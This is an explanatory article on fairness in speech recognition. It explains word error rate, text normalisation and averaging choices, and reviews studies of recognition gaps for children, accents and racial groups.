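# Fairness of speech recognition across speaker groups, and the case for reporting errors by group and by speaker

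## What does a speech recogniser do, and what does its word error rate measure?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that converts recorded or live speech into text. Dictation, voice assistants, captions, in-car controls and transcription services depend on it. It makes more mistakes for some people than for others. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) compared the published studies. They found agreement that ASR performs poorly for children and near-agreement about non-native speakers, but contradictory results for women and men and for older adults.

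Developers usually report a recogniser's accuracy as a single word error rate (WER) for all speakers in a test set. Some argue that anyone who publishes this overall rate should publish the rates for speaker groups and individual speakers alongside it, because a system can do well on average while failing a minority of its users, and the average doesn't show this.

### From sound to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, processes a recording. Whisper starts from 16,000 readings of the sound wave per second. It moves a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and, at each step, measures the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. A neural network called the encoder then converts these measurements into a sequence of vectors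 (lists of numbers), each reflecting a short stretch of sound and its surroundings.

Most recognisers work similarly up to this point. They differ in how they turn the vectors into words, and especially in the role of a language model, a system that estimates which word is likely to come next given the words so far.

The recogniser wav2vec 2.0, which dates from 2020, has no language model. According to Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, its makers hid random stretches of untranscribed speech and trained the network to pick out the right representation of each hidden stretch from a set of decoys. They then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a smaller, targeted set of recordings, in this case transcribed ones. For every time step, the finished network gives a probability for each letter and for a special "blank".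 Software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". This method is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The letter at one step does not depend on the letters already written, so nothing in the design favours "red cup" over "red kup". Developers often attach a separate language model to correct such spellings.

Whisper has a decoder as well as an encoder. The decoder writes the transcript one piece at a time, based on both the sound and the text so far, and Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model". OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and it learned to reproduce patterns in those transcripts. Early versions inserted plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many of the training transcripts named the speaker. A short round of fine-tuning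 on transcripts without names fixed this. A decoder of this kind may still hallucinate, producing text that matches nothing the speaker said, and may do so more often with some accents than with others.

The newest recognisers replace the decoder with a large language model (LLM) already trained on huge amounts of text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which an encoder produces 12.5 vectors per second of speech, a projector converts them into a form the LLM accepts, and the LLM writes the transcript. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and IBM's Granite-Speech use the same design. Granite-Speech also leaves its original LLM unchanged, so users can switch off the speech components and get the text model back, according to *Granite-speech* (2025). The Qwen Team argues that an LLM's knowledge of the world helps with names, noise and dialects. The LLM may also make transcripts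 of unusual speech closer to standard written English than what was said, but this has to be tested. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer family that can optionally "polish" the transcript, and any score based on word-for-word agreement can count those changes as errors.

All these designs are still in use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks recognisers. In March 2026, LLM-based systems held six of the top ten places for short English recordings, while the best CTC system came 34th. CTC is still used because it is fast. The 34th-placed system transcribes 2,730 seconds of audio per second, compared with 418 for Canary-Qwen. Live captioning and phones often use another design, the transducer, which adds a small internal language model and writes words as the sound arrives.

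In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues ran nine recognisers on three English test sets, including LibriSpeech and Fair-Speech. LibriSpeech contains recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks, and Fair-Speech of people in the United States reading prompts into their phones. The table gives the overall error rates on these two sets for five of the recognisers.

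| Recogniser | Where its language model comes from | LibriSpeech | Fair-Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | none | 1.79% | 32.15% |
| Whisper large-v3 | transcripts of speech | 1.92% | 7.79% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | pretrained LLM | 1.60% | 4.73% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | pretrained LLM | 1.61% | 6.60% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | pretrained LLM | 2.42% | 8.04% |

Wav2vec 2.0 and Qwen3-ASR have similar error rates on audiobooks, but on phone recordings wav2vec 2.0 makes almost seven times as many errors. Its lack of a language model may be one cause. Another may be that the version tested was fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, the audiobook corpus, and Ginjala and colleagues attribute its poor results on phone recordings to that mismatch. Whatever the cause, an error rate describes how a recogniser performs on a particular test set.

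### Counting the errors

To compute WER, someone first has to write down what the speaker really said. This is the reference transcript. Software then lines up the recogniser's output with it so that the fewest possible corrections turn one into the other, and counts the corrections:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose a speaker says "put the red cup on the table" and the recogniser writes "put a red cup the table now".

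| Reference | put | the | red | cup | on | the | table | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | put | a | red | cup | – | the | table | now |
| Error | | S | | | D | | | I |

That makes three errors in seven words, or 43%.

WER can exceed 100% because insertions add to the numerator but not the denominator. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser writes "stop it right now", the three extra words give a WER of 300%. Whole test sets can also exceed 100%, and Radford and colleagues report 120.3% for the smallest Whisper model on Persian. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, because it deletes every word and inserts none, so a recogniser that produced nothing would have scored better than that model. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) caps each utterance's WER at 100% so that a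 few extreme outputs don't dominate the average.

### Cleaning the text before scoring

A program that compares strings of characters treats "Dr. Smith's" and "doctor smiths" as different. This rarely mattered with older recognisers, which mostly produced plain text without capitals or punctuation. Whisper's output includes both, and *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) explains that this made it necessary to clean up both transcripts thoroughly before scoring, a step called text normalisation. OpenAI's normaliser for English removes punctuation, anything in brackets, and fillers such as "um" and "uh". It also expands contractions, turns number words into digits and converts British spellings into American ones.

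Cleaning up transcripts before scoring can lower WER substantially without any change in the recognition. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average WER of 21.83% for a set of raw transcripts, 11.29% for the same transcripts when capitals and punctuation are ignored, and 10.16% after a fuller clean-up.

Normalisation can also hide real errors or count false ones, mostly in languages other than English. OpenAI's routine for those languages removes the vowel signs of Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which are part of the words. It leaves numbers unchanged, so a German transcript with "25" where the reference has "fünfundzwanzig" is counted as wrong even though the number is correct. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) notes that multilingual evaluations commonly rely on this routine. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) scored identical transcripts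 in 52 languages with three normalisers and got average error rates of 43.4%, 39.6% and 35.7%. For one language, their own normaliser gave a rate 24.8 percentage points lower than Whisper's normaliser did. Two published error rates are therefore comparable only if both were calculated with the same normalisation. Since speakers differ in how often they say "um" or repeat a word, the choice of normaliser can also change a measured gap between groups.

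### One number from many speakers

In a hypothetical test, speaker A says 900 words and the recogniser makes 45 errors, a speaker-level error rate of 5%. Speaker B says 100 words and the recogniser makes 40 errors, a rate of 40%. Dividing all errors by all words gives a pooled rate of 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. Averaging the two speakers' rates gives 22.5%.

Both calculations are correct. The pooled rate is the share of words in the test set that the recogniser got wrong, and A spoke nine tenths of the words in the set. The mean over speakers counts each person equally. The two would be the same if A and B had spoken the same number of words. They differ when the people who are hardest to recognise also supply the least speech, as may happen with young children or people who find speaking an effort.

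Researchers also average error rates over utterances, which can mislead because a short utterance counts as much as a long one. If a recogniser writes "yeah" for the one-word answer "yes" and then gets a 19-word sentence entirely right, the mean over utterances is 50%, but the pooled rate is 5%, or one error in 20 words. The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks systems by the mean over datasets, so a five-hour collection counts as much as one of 100 hours.

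Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first and then across the speakers of a group, partly because of the imbalance just described and partly because utterances from one person resemble each other. A thousand sentences from five people are therefore far weaker evidence about a group than a thousand sentences from five hundred people. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) also warns that ignoring this dependence makes results look more certain than they are. The choice of average does not always matter much. When Alsayegh and Masood tested commercial services on people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that affects speech, the mean over utterances and the mean over speakers differed by less than about 1.6 percentage points for the most severely affected speakers.

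No average, however it is calculated, shows how much error rates vary between speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports an average WER of 9.88% for a fine-tuned version of Whisper on 13 speakers. Nine of the 13 had rates below that average, between 6% and 8.5%, and one had a rate of 32.39%.

### What "fair" can mean

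In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) set out seven formal definitions of fairness for speech systems and conclude that no single metric can capture fairness because some of the definitions conflict. For speech recognition, the practical disagreement is among three ideas.

Most studies define fairness as equal error rates across groups. Herron and colleagues, for example, count a recogniser as fair with respect to an attribute such as gender if the gap in error rate between groups is statistically negligible. Researchers report the gap either as an absolute difference, in percentage points, or as a max/min ratio, the highest group rate divided by the lowest. Error rates of 4% and 12% differ by 8 points, as do rates of 30% and 38%, but the ratio is 3 for the first pair and about 1.3 for the second.

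Equal error rates across groups are a weak goal on their own, as Ginjala and colleagues' comparison of nine recognisers across ethnic groups on Fair-Speech shows. The most equal recogniser was wav2vec 2.0, whose highest group WER was 1.58 times its lowest, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%, whereas Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a ratio of about 3 and a WER of 8.45% for Black speakers. Fairness would be a poor reason to recommend wav2vec 2.0 to a Black user. Ginjala and colleagues call its result "low-accuracy parity" and recommend that researchers report each group's error rate next to any measure of disparity.

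A minimum standard avoids that problem. It counts a recogniser as fair if everyone's error rate stays below some ceiling, even if the rates differ. A model with a good average can still fail such a standard. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) reports that a small Whisper model had a mean WER of 7.89% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, when the recordings were grouped by a proxy for speaker identity, yet 25.5% of those groups were above 10%. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the ceiling, and an error rate that is tolerable for a voice search is not tolerable for a prescription.

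Others care about equal usefulness, meaning whether people get what they wanted from the software. WER is only a proxy for this, since it gives every word the same weight. Alsayegh and Masood point out that WER penalises writing "medication" for "medicine" as much as writing "medication" for "celebration". When they also scored transcripts for preserved meaning, the results mostly tracked WER. The exceptions were utterances with many errors in which part of the meaning survived, so WER was least informative for the speech that was recognised worst. Kuhn and Zimmermann are more sceptical of WER, and cite several studies in which it correlated only weakly with people's judgements of transcript quality.

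Some researchers combine accuracy and equality in one score. *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Fairness* (2026), which concerns speakers with cleft lip and palate, uses

fairness score = −α × (average error rate of the two groups) − β × (absolute gap between them)

where α and β are weights and a higher score is better. Consider one recogniser with group rates of 4% and 12%, and another with 20% for both groups. With both weights at 1 the scores are −16 and −20, and the unequal recogniser wins. With β at 2 they are −24 and −20, and the recogniser that serves both groups worse comes out as the fairer one.

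## How well is children's speech recognised?

Speech recognisers make more errors with children than with adults, and the most with preschoolers. Even a 2026 model trained specially on children's speech gets about three words in ten wrong at ages three and four. Age is only part of the reason, because recordings of children are also often noisy and their utterances short, and both raise error rates.

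### Why children are hard to recognise

A child's vocal tract, the airway between the vocal cords and the lips, is shorter than an adult's, so it resonates at higher frequencies. As a rough guide, a 17 cm tube closed at one end has its lowest resonance at about 500 Hz, and a 12 cm tube at about 700 Hz. Children's voices are also higher in pitch. A recogniser such as Whisper measures energy in fixed frequency bands, so a child's vowel falls in different bands from the same vowel spoken by the adults who supply most of the training data.

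Young children's pronunciation also varies more than adults' does, both from child to child and within one child over time, as Barbaro, Gena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech*. Children substitute or skip sounds, hesitate, correct themselves, speak in short phrases and often take a long time to finish a sentence.

Some of children's mispronunciations follow regular patterns. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* gives English examples in which children replace a sound made at the back of the mouth with one made at the front ("tup" for "cup"), drop a syllable ("nana" for "banana") or swap sounds within a word ("ephelant" for "elephant"). "Pasketti", for "spaghetti", combines several changes.

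The correct transcript of a child's speech depends on what it is for. A voice assistant should write "cup" when a child says "tup", but a speech therapist needs to see "tup". Barbaro and colleagues argue that ordinary recognisers don't suit therapists because they produce standard spelling, which hides the errors that matter for diagnosis. Their system, Broca, writes phonetic symbols. They trained it on adult speech and then on 165 minutes of recordings from 15 Italian children, and it reached a weighted phoneme error rate of 13.36%. DrivenData, a company that runs data-science competitions, counts the intended word as correct in its word error rates. The Dutch studies discussed below score recognisers against what the child said, including any misreadings.

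In *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025) tried to separate the causes of errors. Simple correlations can mislead here because older children differ from younger ones in several ways at once. They therefore drew a diagram of which factors influence which, with age affecting errors both directly and through pronunciation. They then used the diagram to estimate how much each factor by itself changes the error rate in scripted recordings of about 1,000 children from kindergarten to grade 10.

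In all four recognisers that Singh and colleagues tested, the number of words in the recording and the child's age had the largest effects on errors. For substitutions by a small version of Whisper, the estimated effects were −5.10 for the number of words, −3.25 for age, −1.25 for pronunciation quality, −1.21 for the clarity of the voice against the background and 0.62 for the child's sex. A negative sign means that errors fall as the factor rises. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the accuracy of the diagram. The study also kept only recordings in which the child said the target words and nothing else, which probably makes noise and mispronunciation look less important than they are in a classroom.

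The effect of length makes sense for recognisers that use context. In "I want juice in my tup", the other words suggest "cup", but when a child says only "tup", the software has no other words to use. Young children mostly speak in short utterances. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILDES-Aligned*, cut recordings from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations between children and adults, into about 500,000 clips of children speaking. The clips average just over four words, even though the researchers had joined utterances that followed each other closely.

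There are also few recordings of children's speech for training recognisers. Zheng and colleagues list the main English collections: CMU Kids has 9 hours, the OGI Kids' Speech corpus about 75, and My Science Tutor (MyST) 393, of which only about half are transcribed. Whisper, by comparison, was trained on 680,000 hours. The new CHILDES clips add 413 hours, which is a lot for this field. According to Barbaro and colleagues, recordings are scarce partly because of consent and privacy rules, and partly because small children can't sit and record for hours.

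### Children compared with adults

In June 2025, DrivenData used three collections of preschool recordings to test Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on a small amount of child speech. Error rates for children under six ranged from 40% to 76%. DrivenData compared these rates with 6–7% for leading recognisers on adult speech and 8–10% for professional human transcribers.

The adult figures come from the Open ASR Leaderboard, whose recordings differ from the children's in setting, task and equipment. Age is therefore one of several differences between the two sets of figures.

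A better comparison uses child and adult speech from the same recording. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, fine-tuned Whisper on conversations between one child and one adult, and scored its recognition of each speaker separately. The conversations came from two collections. Playlogue consists mostly of preschoolers playing with parents, clinicians or researchers, and the other contains interviews from a standard autism assessment, with children aged 3 to 13.

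| Recordings | Children | Adults | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preschoolers at play | 48.4% | 19.8% | 28.6 points | 2.4 |
| Clinical interviews | 35.0% | 8.4% | 26.6 points | 4.2 |

These rates also count words that the software attributed to the wrong speaker, but these mistakes add only one or two points on average. The adults in the play sessions had an error rate about three times the benchmark figure for adults, even though the recogniser had trained on similar recordings. So some of the gap that DrivenData reported probably comes from the recordings rather than the children. But a gap of more than 26 points remains when the child and the adult are in the same room and the same conversation. This comparison is also imperfect, because an interviewer asking prepared questions has an easier task than a child answering them.

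The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* reports lower error rates for children than the other studies do. Its figures are 15–21% at ages 6 to 10 and up to 35% at ages 4 to 6, compared with 5% for adults. The groups rank in the same order across the studies, but the size of the gaps between them varies.

### Error rates by age

From January to April 2026, DrivenData ran a competition called On Top of Pasketti to find better recognisers of children's speech. The organisers assembled 560,000 utterances, more than 515 hours of speech. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz report in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* that the winning entry for word transcription had an error rate of 19.4%, less than half that of Whisper or KidWhisper. All three winners in that category had fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

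Some of the remaining errors were extreme. When one child said "firetruck", the output was "why do not you wear", a word error rate of 500%. The odd phrasing probably comes from the scoring. The competition used OpenAI's English normaliser, which expands contractions, so the recogniser may well have written "why don't you wear", which would have been a 400% error rate before normalisation.

DrivenData then retrained the winning approach on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children and released the result as pasketti-word. On recordings kept out of training, it had a lower error rate than medium-sized versions of Whisper and KidWhisper in every age group. In *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, Li (2026) tested Parakeet, an NVIDIA recogniser that uses the transducer design, on recordings from the same competition without first adapting it to children's speech.

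| Recogniser | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–7 | Ages 8–11 | Ages 12 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, unadapted | 58.2% | 34.2% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| pasketti-word | 31% | 11% | 10% | 5% |

The two rows come from different test recordings, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of improvement. In both rows, errors fall steeply from age 3 to age 11.

The last column needs care because, as Li explains, the oldest group's recordings contain only single words from pronunciation tests. When Li trained a small add-on for Parakeet on children's speech, the error rate for this group dropped from 41.1% to 4.8%, but for ages three and four it dropped only from 58.2% to about 37%. Evidently, most of the errors on the oldest group came from the unfamiliar task and could be fixed with some training, whereas the preschoolers' speech stayed hard to recognise. The 5% for pasketti-word likewise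 doesn't show how well it would transcribe a teenager in conversation.

Singh and colleagues found the same pattern. Whisper's error rate fell from 84.6% in kindergarten to 37.5% in grade 1 and 17.5% in grade 4. It then rose from 18.7% in grade 5 to 30.3% in grade 6, where the script changes from sentences to mostly single words. More than half of the kindergarten errors were insertions.

Li's test also shows how an overall error rate can mislead. Parakeet's overall rate was 23.8%, lower than the mean of 37.1% over the four age groups, because children aged 8 to 11 supplied about 12 of the 20 hours of speech. A preschool teacher who relied on the overall rate would expect fewer than half the errors that Parakeet made with three- and four-year-olds. The preschool figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from only 13 children.

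### Noise, task and choice of test

Recognisers can also have very high error rates on older children's speech. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, tested nine recognisers on two collections of Dutch children reading aloud. A medium-sized Whisper model, fine-tuned on about eight hours of Dutch children's speech, had an error rate of 5.54% on JASMIN, which has little background noise, and 70.37% on DART, which has a lot of noise and microphones of varying quality. No recogniser had a lower error rate on DART, and three exceeded 98%, including a fine-tuned one.

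Age can explain little of this, since the JASMIN children were 7 to 11 and the DART children were in third grade. Reading mistakes can't explain it either. Before scoring, Lathouwers and colleagues removed DART recordings that had marked disfluencies or on which the two annotators disagreed. Children had misread about 20% of the prompts in the remaining recordings, compared with more than half in JASMIN.

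The fine-tuned models had an advantage on JASMIN because their training recordings came from it, and some of the same children may appear in both the training and test sets. But Whisper without fine-tuning also did much better on JASMIN, with an error rate of 16.94%, compared with 77.57% on DART.

The main differences left are noise and the task. JASMIN consists mostly of sentences, while over 90% of the DART items scored were single words. The study can't separate the effect of noise from that of the task. In Singh and colleagues' results, Whisper's error rate rose by about 12 points when the script changed from sentences to mostly single words. If the effect is similar in Dutch, noise and poor microphones account for most of the 60-point difference. That is a guess based on another language and a smaller model, but results from the competition also point to noise.

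Kotaro Watanabe, who won the word-transcription category, tested Parakeet before and after training it on the competition's recordings of children. Flasterstein and colleagues report that this training cut its error rate on the public test from 32.0% to 23.5%. On noisy classroom recordings, where other people were talking in the background, it fell only from 56.8% to 56.1%. Watanabe's final system, which combined several versions of Qwen3-ASR, had an error rate of 18.9% on the public test and 48.4% in noisy classrooms.

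Error rates vary with the speaking task, even within one collection. A second paper by Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, split JASMIN into reading and dialogue. Whisper's error rate was 16.7% for reading and 37.8% for dialogue. Fine-tuning lowered these to 5.1% and 14.4%, which left the rate for dialogue nearly three times the rate for reading.

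Conversation is not always harder, though. The same paper reports an error rate of 6.8% for Whisper on English dialogues with children in grades 2 to 6. These recordings lasted 100 seconds on average, so Whisper had plenty of context. This is close to leading recognisers' error rates on adult benchmarks, which suggests that recognisers can now handle longer speech from primary-school children well in some settings.

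Published figures can also disagree about the same recogniser and the same collection. For Whisper on MyST, in which children in grades 3 to 5 talk with a science tutor:

- *KIRA* (2026), which describes a reading-screening system, gives 38.1% for the large version;
- Singh and colleagues give 21.6% for a small one, after removing recordings longer than 30 seconds;
- *ChildVox* (2026) gives 14.8% for a large one.

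Larger versions of Whisper normally make fewer errors, so size can't account for this order. It more likely reflects differences in which recordings the researchers kept, how they prepared the models and how they normalised the text. The ranking of recognisers also differs between papers. In *KIRA*, Parakeet has the lowest error rate of seven models before fine-tuning, at 13.9%, and Whisper has the highest. In *ChildVox*, Whisper ranks first and Parakeet second.

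A developer's own test can be just as misleading. One competitor, ZFTurbo, reports in *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* an error rate of 10.05% on recordings set aside for validation and 20.37% on the competition's hidden test. A school choosing a recogniser would learn more from a small trial with its own pupils than from any of these numbers.

### Picking out reliable transcripts

A recogniser with a high error rate may still be useful if its users can tell which transcripts to believe. Lathouwers and colleagues found a simple way to do this for children who read aloud. The software compares the recogniser's output with the text the child was supposed to read and accepts the transcript if the two match exactly. If they differ, a person has to check the recording, because either the child or the recogniser may have made the mistake.

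The method works because a recogniser that gets a child's words wrong is unlikely to output the exact prompt by chance. With the fine-tuned medium Whisper, the method accepted 651 of 1,550 JASMIN recordings, and 640 of the accepted transcripts were correct. On the full DART collection, it accepted 424 of 2,343 recordings, and 421 of the transcripts (more than 99%) were correct, although the recogniser got about 70% of the words wrong on the cleaned-up part of that collection.

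However, the method leaves many good transcripts unused. It accepted 89% of the correctly read JASMIN recordings but only 33% of those in DART. It can also miss a misreading if the recogniser outputs the prompted word instead of the word the child said. In one case the prompt was "schrapen" (to scrape), the child said "schrappen" (to delete), and the recogniser wrote "schrapen", so the software accepted the transcript. Missing such an error would be a serious fault in a reading test.

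Dialogue has no prompt to compare the transcript with, so Lathouwers and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each transcript contained repetitions or words that didn't fit. They accepted a transcript only if GPT-5 found neither and two versions of Whisper had produced identical text. They accepted transcripts for 40.5% of the Dutch dialogue utterances and 21.0% of the English ones, and 97–98% of the accepted transcripts were correct.

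Both methods favour fluent children. A child who stumbles over words or speaks in unusual sentences will have fewer transcripts accepted, so people will mostly check recordings of children who already have difficulty. Researchers who use only the accepted transcripts as training data would also have too few examples of the speech that recognisers handle worst.

### Differences between children of the same age

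Children of the same age can differ a good deal. Xu and colleagues grouped the children in the clinical interviews by age and by a ten-point score for the severity of autism-related behaviour, where 1 to 3 is low and 6 to 10 is high. The table gives the error rates of their fine-tuned large Whisper model.

| Severity | Aged 8 or under | Over 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| High | 42.0% | 38.8% |

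Severity made a difference of 6 to 9 points, while age made a difference of at most 3. Age may matter little here because this version of the assessment is for children who already speak fluently. The high-severity results come from only 42 sessions. Many of the children without an autism diagnosis had other conditions, such as ADHD or a language disorder, so the table doesn't compare autistic children with typically developing ones.

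Children with speech impairments have received less attention. *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* covers stuttering, cerebral palsy and articulation problems caused by hearing loss, among other conditions, and reports substantial errors for every recogniser tested, including Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

A child's sex seems to have little effect on recognition. Singh and colleagues saw no notable difference between boys and girls in the pattern of error rates, and sex had the smallest overall effect of the factors they estimated.

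Few recent studies compare children by race, dialect or first language, and the collections of recordings are part of the problem. MyST, one of the largest, doesn't record the age or sex of its speakers, as Singh and colleagues note. JASMIN includes non-native speakers of Dutch, but Lathouwers and colleagues used only the native-speaking children. DrivenData does break down pasketti-word's results by race, sex, speech pathology and setting in the documentation released with the model. Flasterstein and colleagues list pupils who don't speak "Standard" American English among those whose speech is especially hard to transcribe, and recommend collecting more recordings of certain dialects. There is still little evidence on whether the error rate for five-year-olds who speak a minority dialect is typical for their age or considerably higher.

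## How large are the gaps between accents, dialects and racial groups, and are they shrinking?

In a 2020 test, five leading commercial recognisers made almost twice as many errors for Black Americans as for white Americans. The best recent recognisers make far fewer errors for both groups and across many accents. However, the ratio between the groups' error rates has not reliably fallen, and a new recogniser may make more errors on a given accent than an older one did.

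### Early tests

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) checked the captions for 80 people who had filmed themselves reading a list of words to show their accents. There were eight men and eight women each from California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. The captions had more errors for the Scots than for the Americans or the New Zealanders. The task was harder than most uses of speech recognition because the words were isolated and chosen from those that people pronounce in several ways, such as "pecan" and "route".

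Tatman had no information on the speakers' race, but *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) compared racial groups as well as four American dialects. YouTube's captions had the fewest errors for white speakers and for speakers of General American, an accent with few regional features. Microsoft's Bing Speech also had error rates that varied by group, but these differences were not statistically reliable.

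### Five commercial services in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test of speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, using recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white adults. The Black interviewees spoke African American English to varying degrees. This variety has its own regular pronunciation and grammar. For example, a speaker may say "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor".

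The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and selected 2,141 from each group so that the two sets had a similar mix of ages, genders and lengths. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service, the most accurate, had rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The groups differed even more in the share of snippets with useless transcripts, those with an error rate above 50%, which was 23% for Black speakers and 1.6% for white speakers.

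Error rates also varied by place. A linguist counted features of African American English in 50 snippets from each of the three places where the Black interviewees lived. The sentence "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five such features in 13 words, including "done" for a completed action and the missing plural ending on "name".

| Place | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect features per 100 words |
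|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 8.8 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 4.7 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | not counted |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | not counted |

Errors rose with the number of dialect features. Black speakers in Rochester, who used the fewest of these features, had a median error rate only two percentage points above that of white speakers in Sacramento. A single figure for all Black speakers therefore doesn't show how widely their error rates varied. But the sample included only 13 people from Rochester, so Koenecke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low rate there was typical of the city. Black men used more dialect features than Black women and had a higher error rate, 41% compared with 30%. The rates for white men and women were 21% and 17%.

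Some of the gap might come from the recordings. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, while interviewers everywhere else used digital recorders. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) raises the problem that the source of a recording can confound such comparisons. Princeville had both the most dialect features and the oldest equipment, so its high error rate could reflect either. But tape can't explain the 31% error rate in Washington, where the interviews were recorded digitally in 2016.

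Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that had been said by both Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age. Most services still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers. The error rates for Black and white speakers were 13% and 7% for Microsoft, 28% and 12% for Apple, and 17% and 11% for Google, which had the smallest ratio. Because the words were the same, the difference must come from the sound. The researchers consider pronunciation and rhythm the likely cause, but recording quality could also contribute.

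A comparison within one region avoids part of this problem. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial services, as they were in 2022, on recordings of consistent quality from Washington State. Speakers read single words inside a fixed sentence.

| Service | White | Black | Yakama (a Native American people) | ChicanX (Mexican American) |
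|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

On average, the gap between Black and white speakers was 5 points, compared with 16 in the 2020 study, and IBM's service had no gap. The gap may have been smaller because word lists leave out dialect grammar and casual pronunciation. Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could change a group's figure considerably. But the direction of the gap agrees with other evidence. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), for example, found that recognition was worse for Black tutors than for white ones.

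### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Developers have since trained much larger models on much more speech. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this alone closes the gaps. They ran 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on recordings that the developers had not used for their own tests. These recognisers included three versions of Whisper, Canary-Qwen, Google's Chirp 3 and several multilingual systems from Meta.

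Metzger and colleagues divided the recordings, which came from four collections, into eight datasets. In each dataset they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The standard was Mainstream US English, the prestige American variety, for seven datasets, and Standard Southern British English for the eighth, which contains accents from Britain and Ireland.

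The gap, averaged over all 16 systems, ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. To see whether the gap was shrinking, the researchers correlated its size with the systems' release order. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before, and 0 would mean no trend.

Only two datasets showed a statistically significant decline in the gap. In the British and Irish dataset the correlation was −0.75, but the gap grew with each of the latest releases. For the newest system it was 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period. In the read sentences from L2-Arctic, a collection of recordings of non-native speakers, the correlation was −0.60. Even the system that did best on the Vietnamese speakers in L2-Arctic had an error rate 10 points higher for them than for speakers of Mainstream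 US English.

Metzger and colleagues then measured how much worse newer systems could be than older ones. They took every pair in which the later system had a higher error rate for an accent, and averaged the increases. For example, if three successive systems have error rates of 10%, 16% and 12%, the second is 6 points worse than the first and the third is 2 points worse than the first, so the mean increase is 4 points. The second and third systems are not counted as a pair because the error rate fell between them.

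| Recordings | Minority accent | Its mean setback (points) | Mean setback for the standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish accents | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
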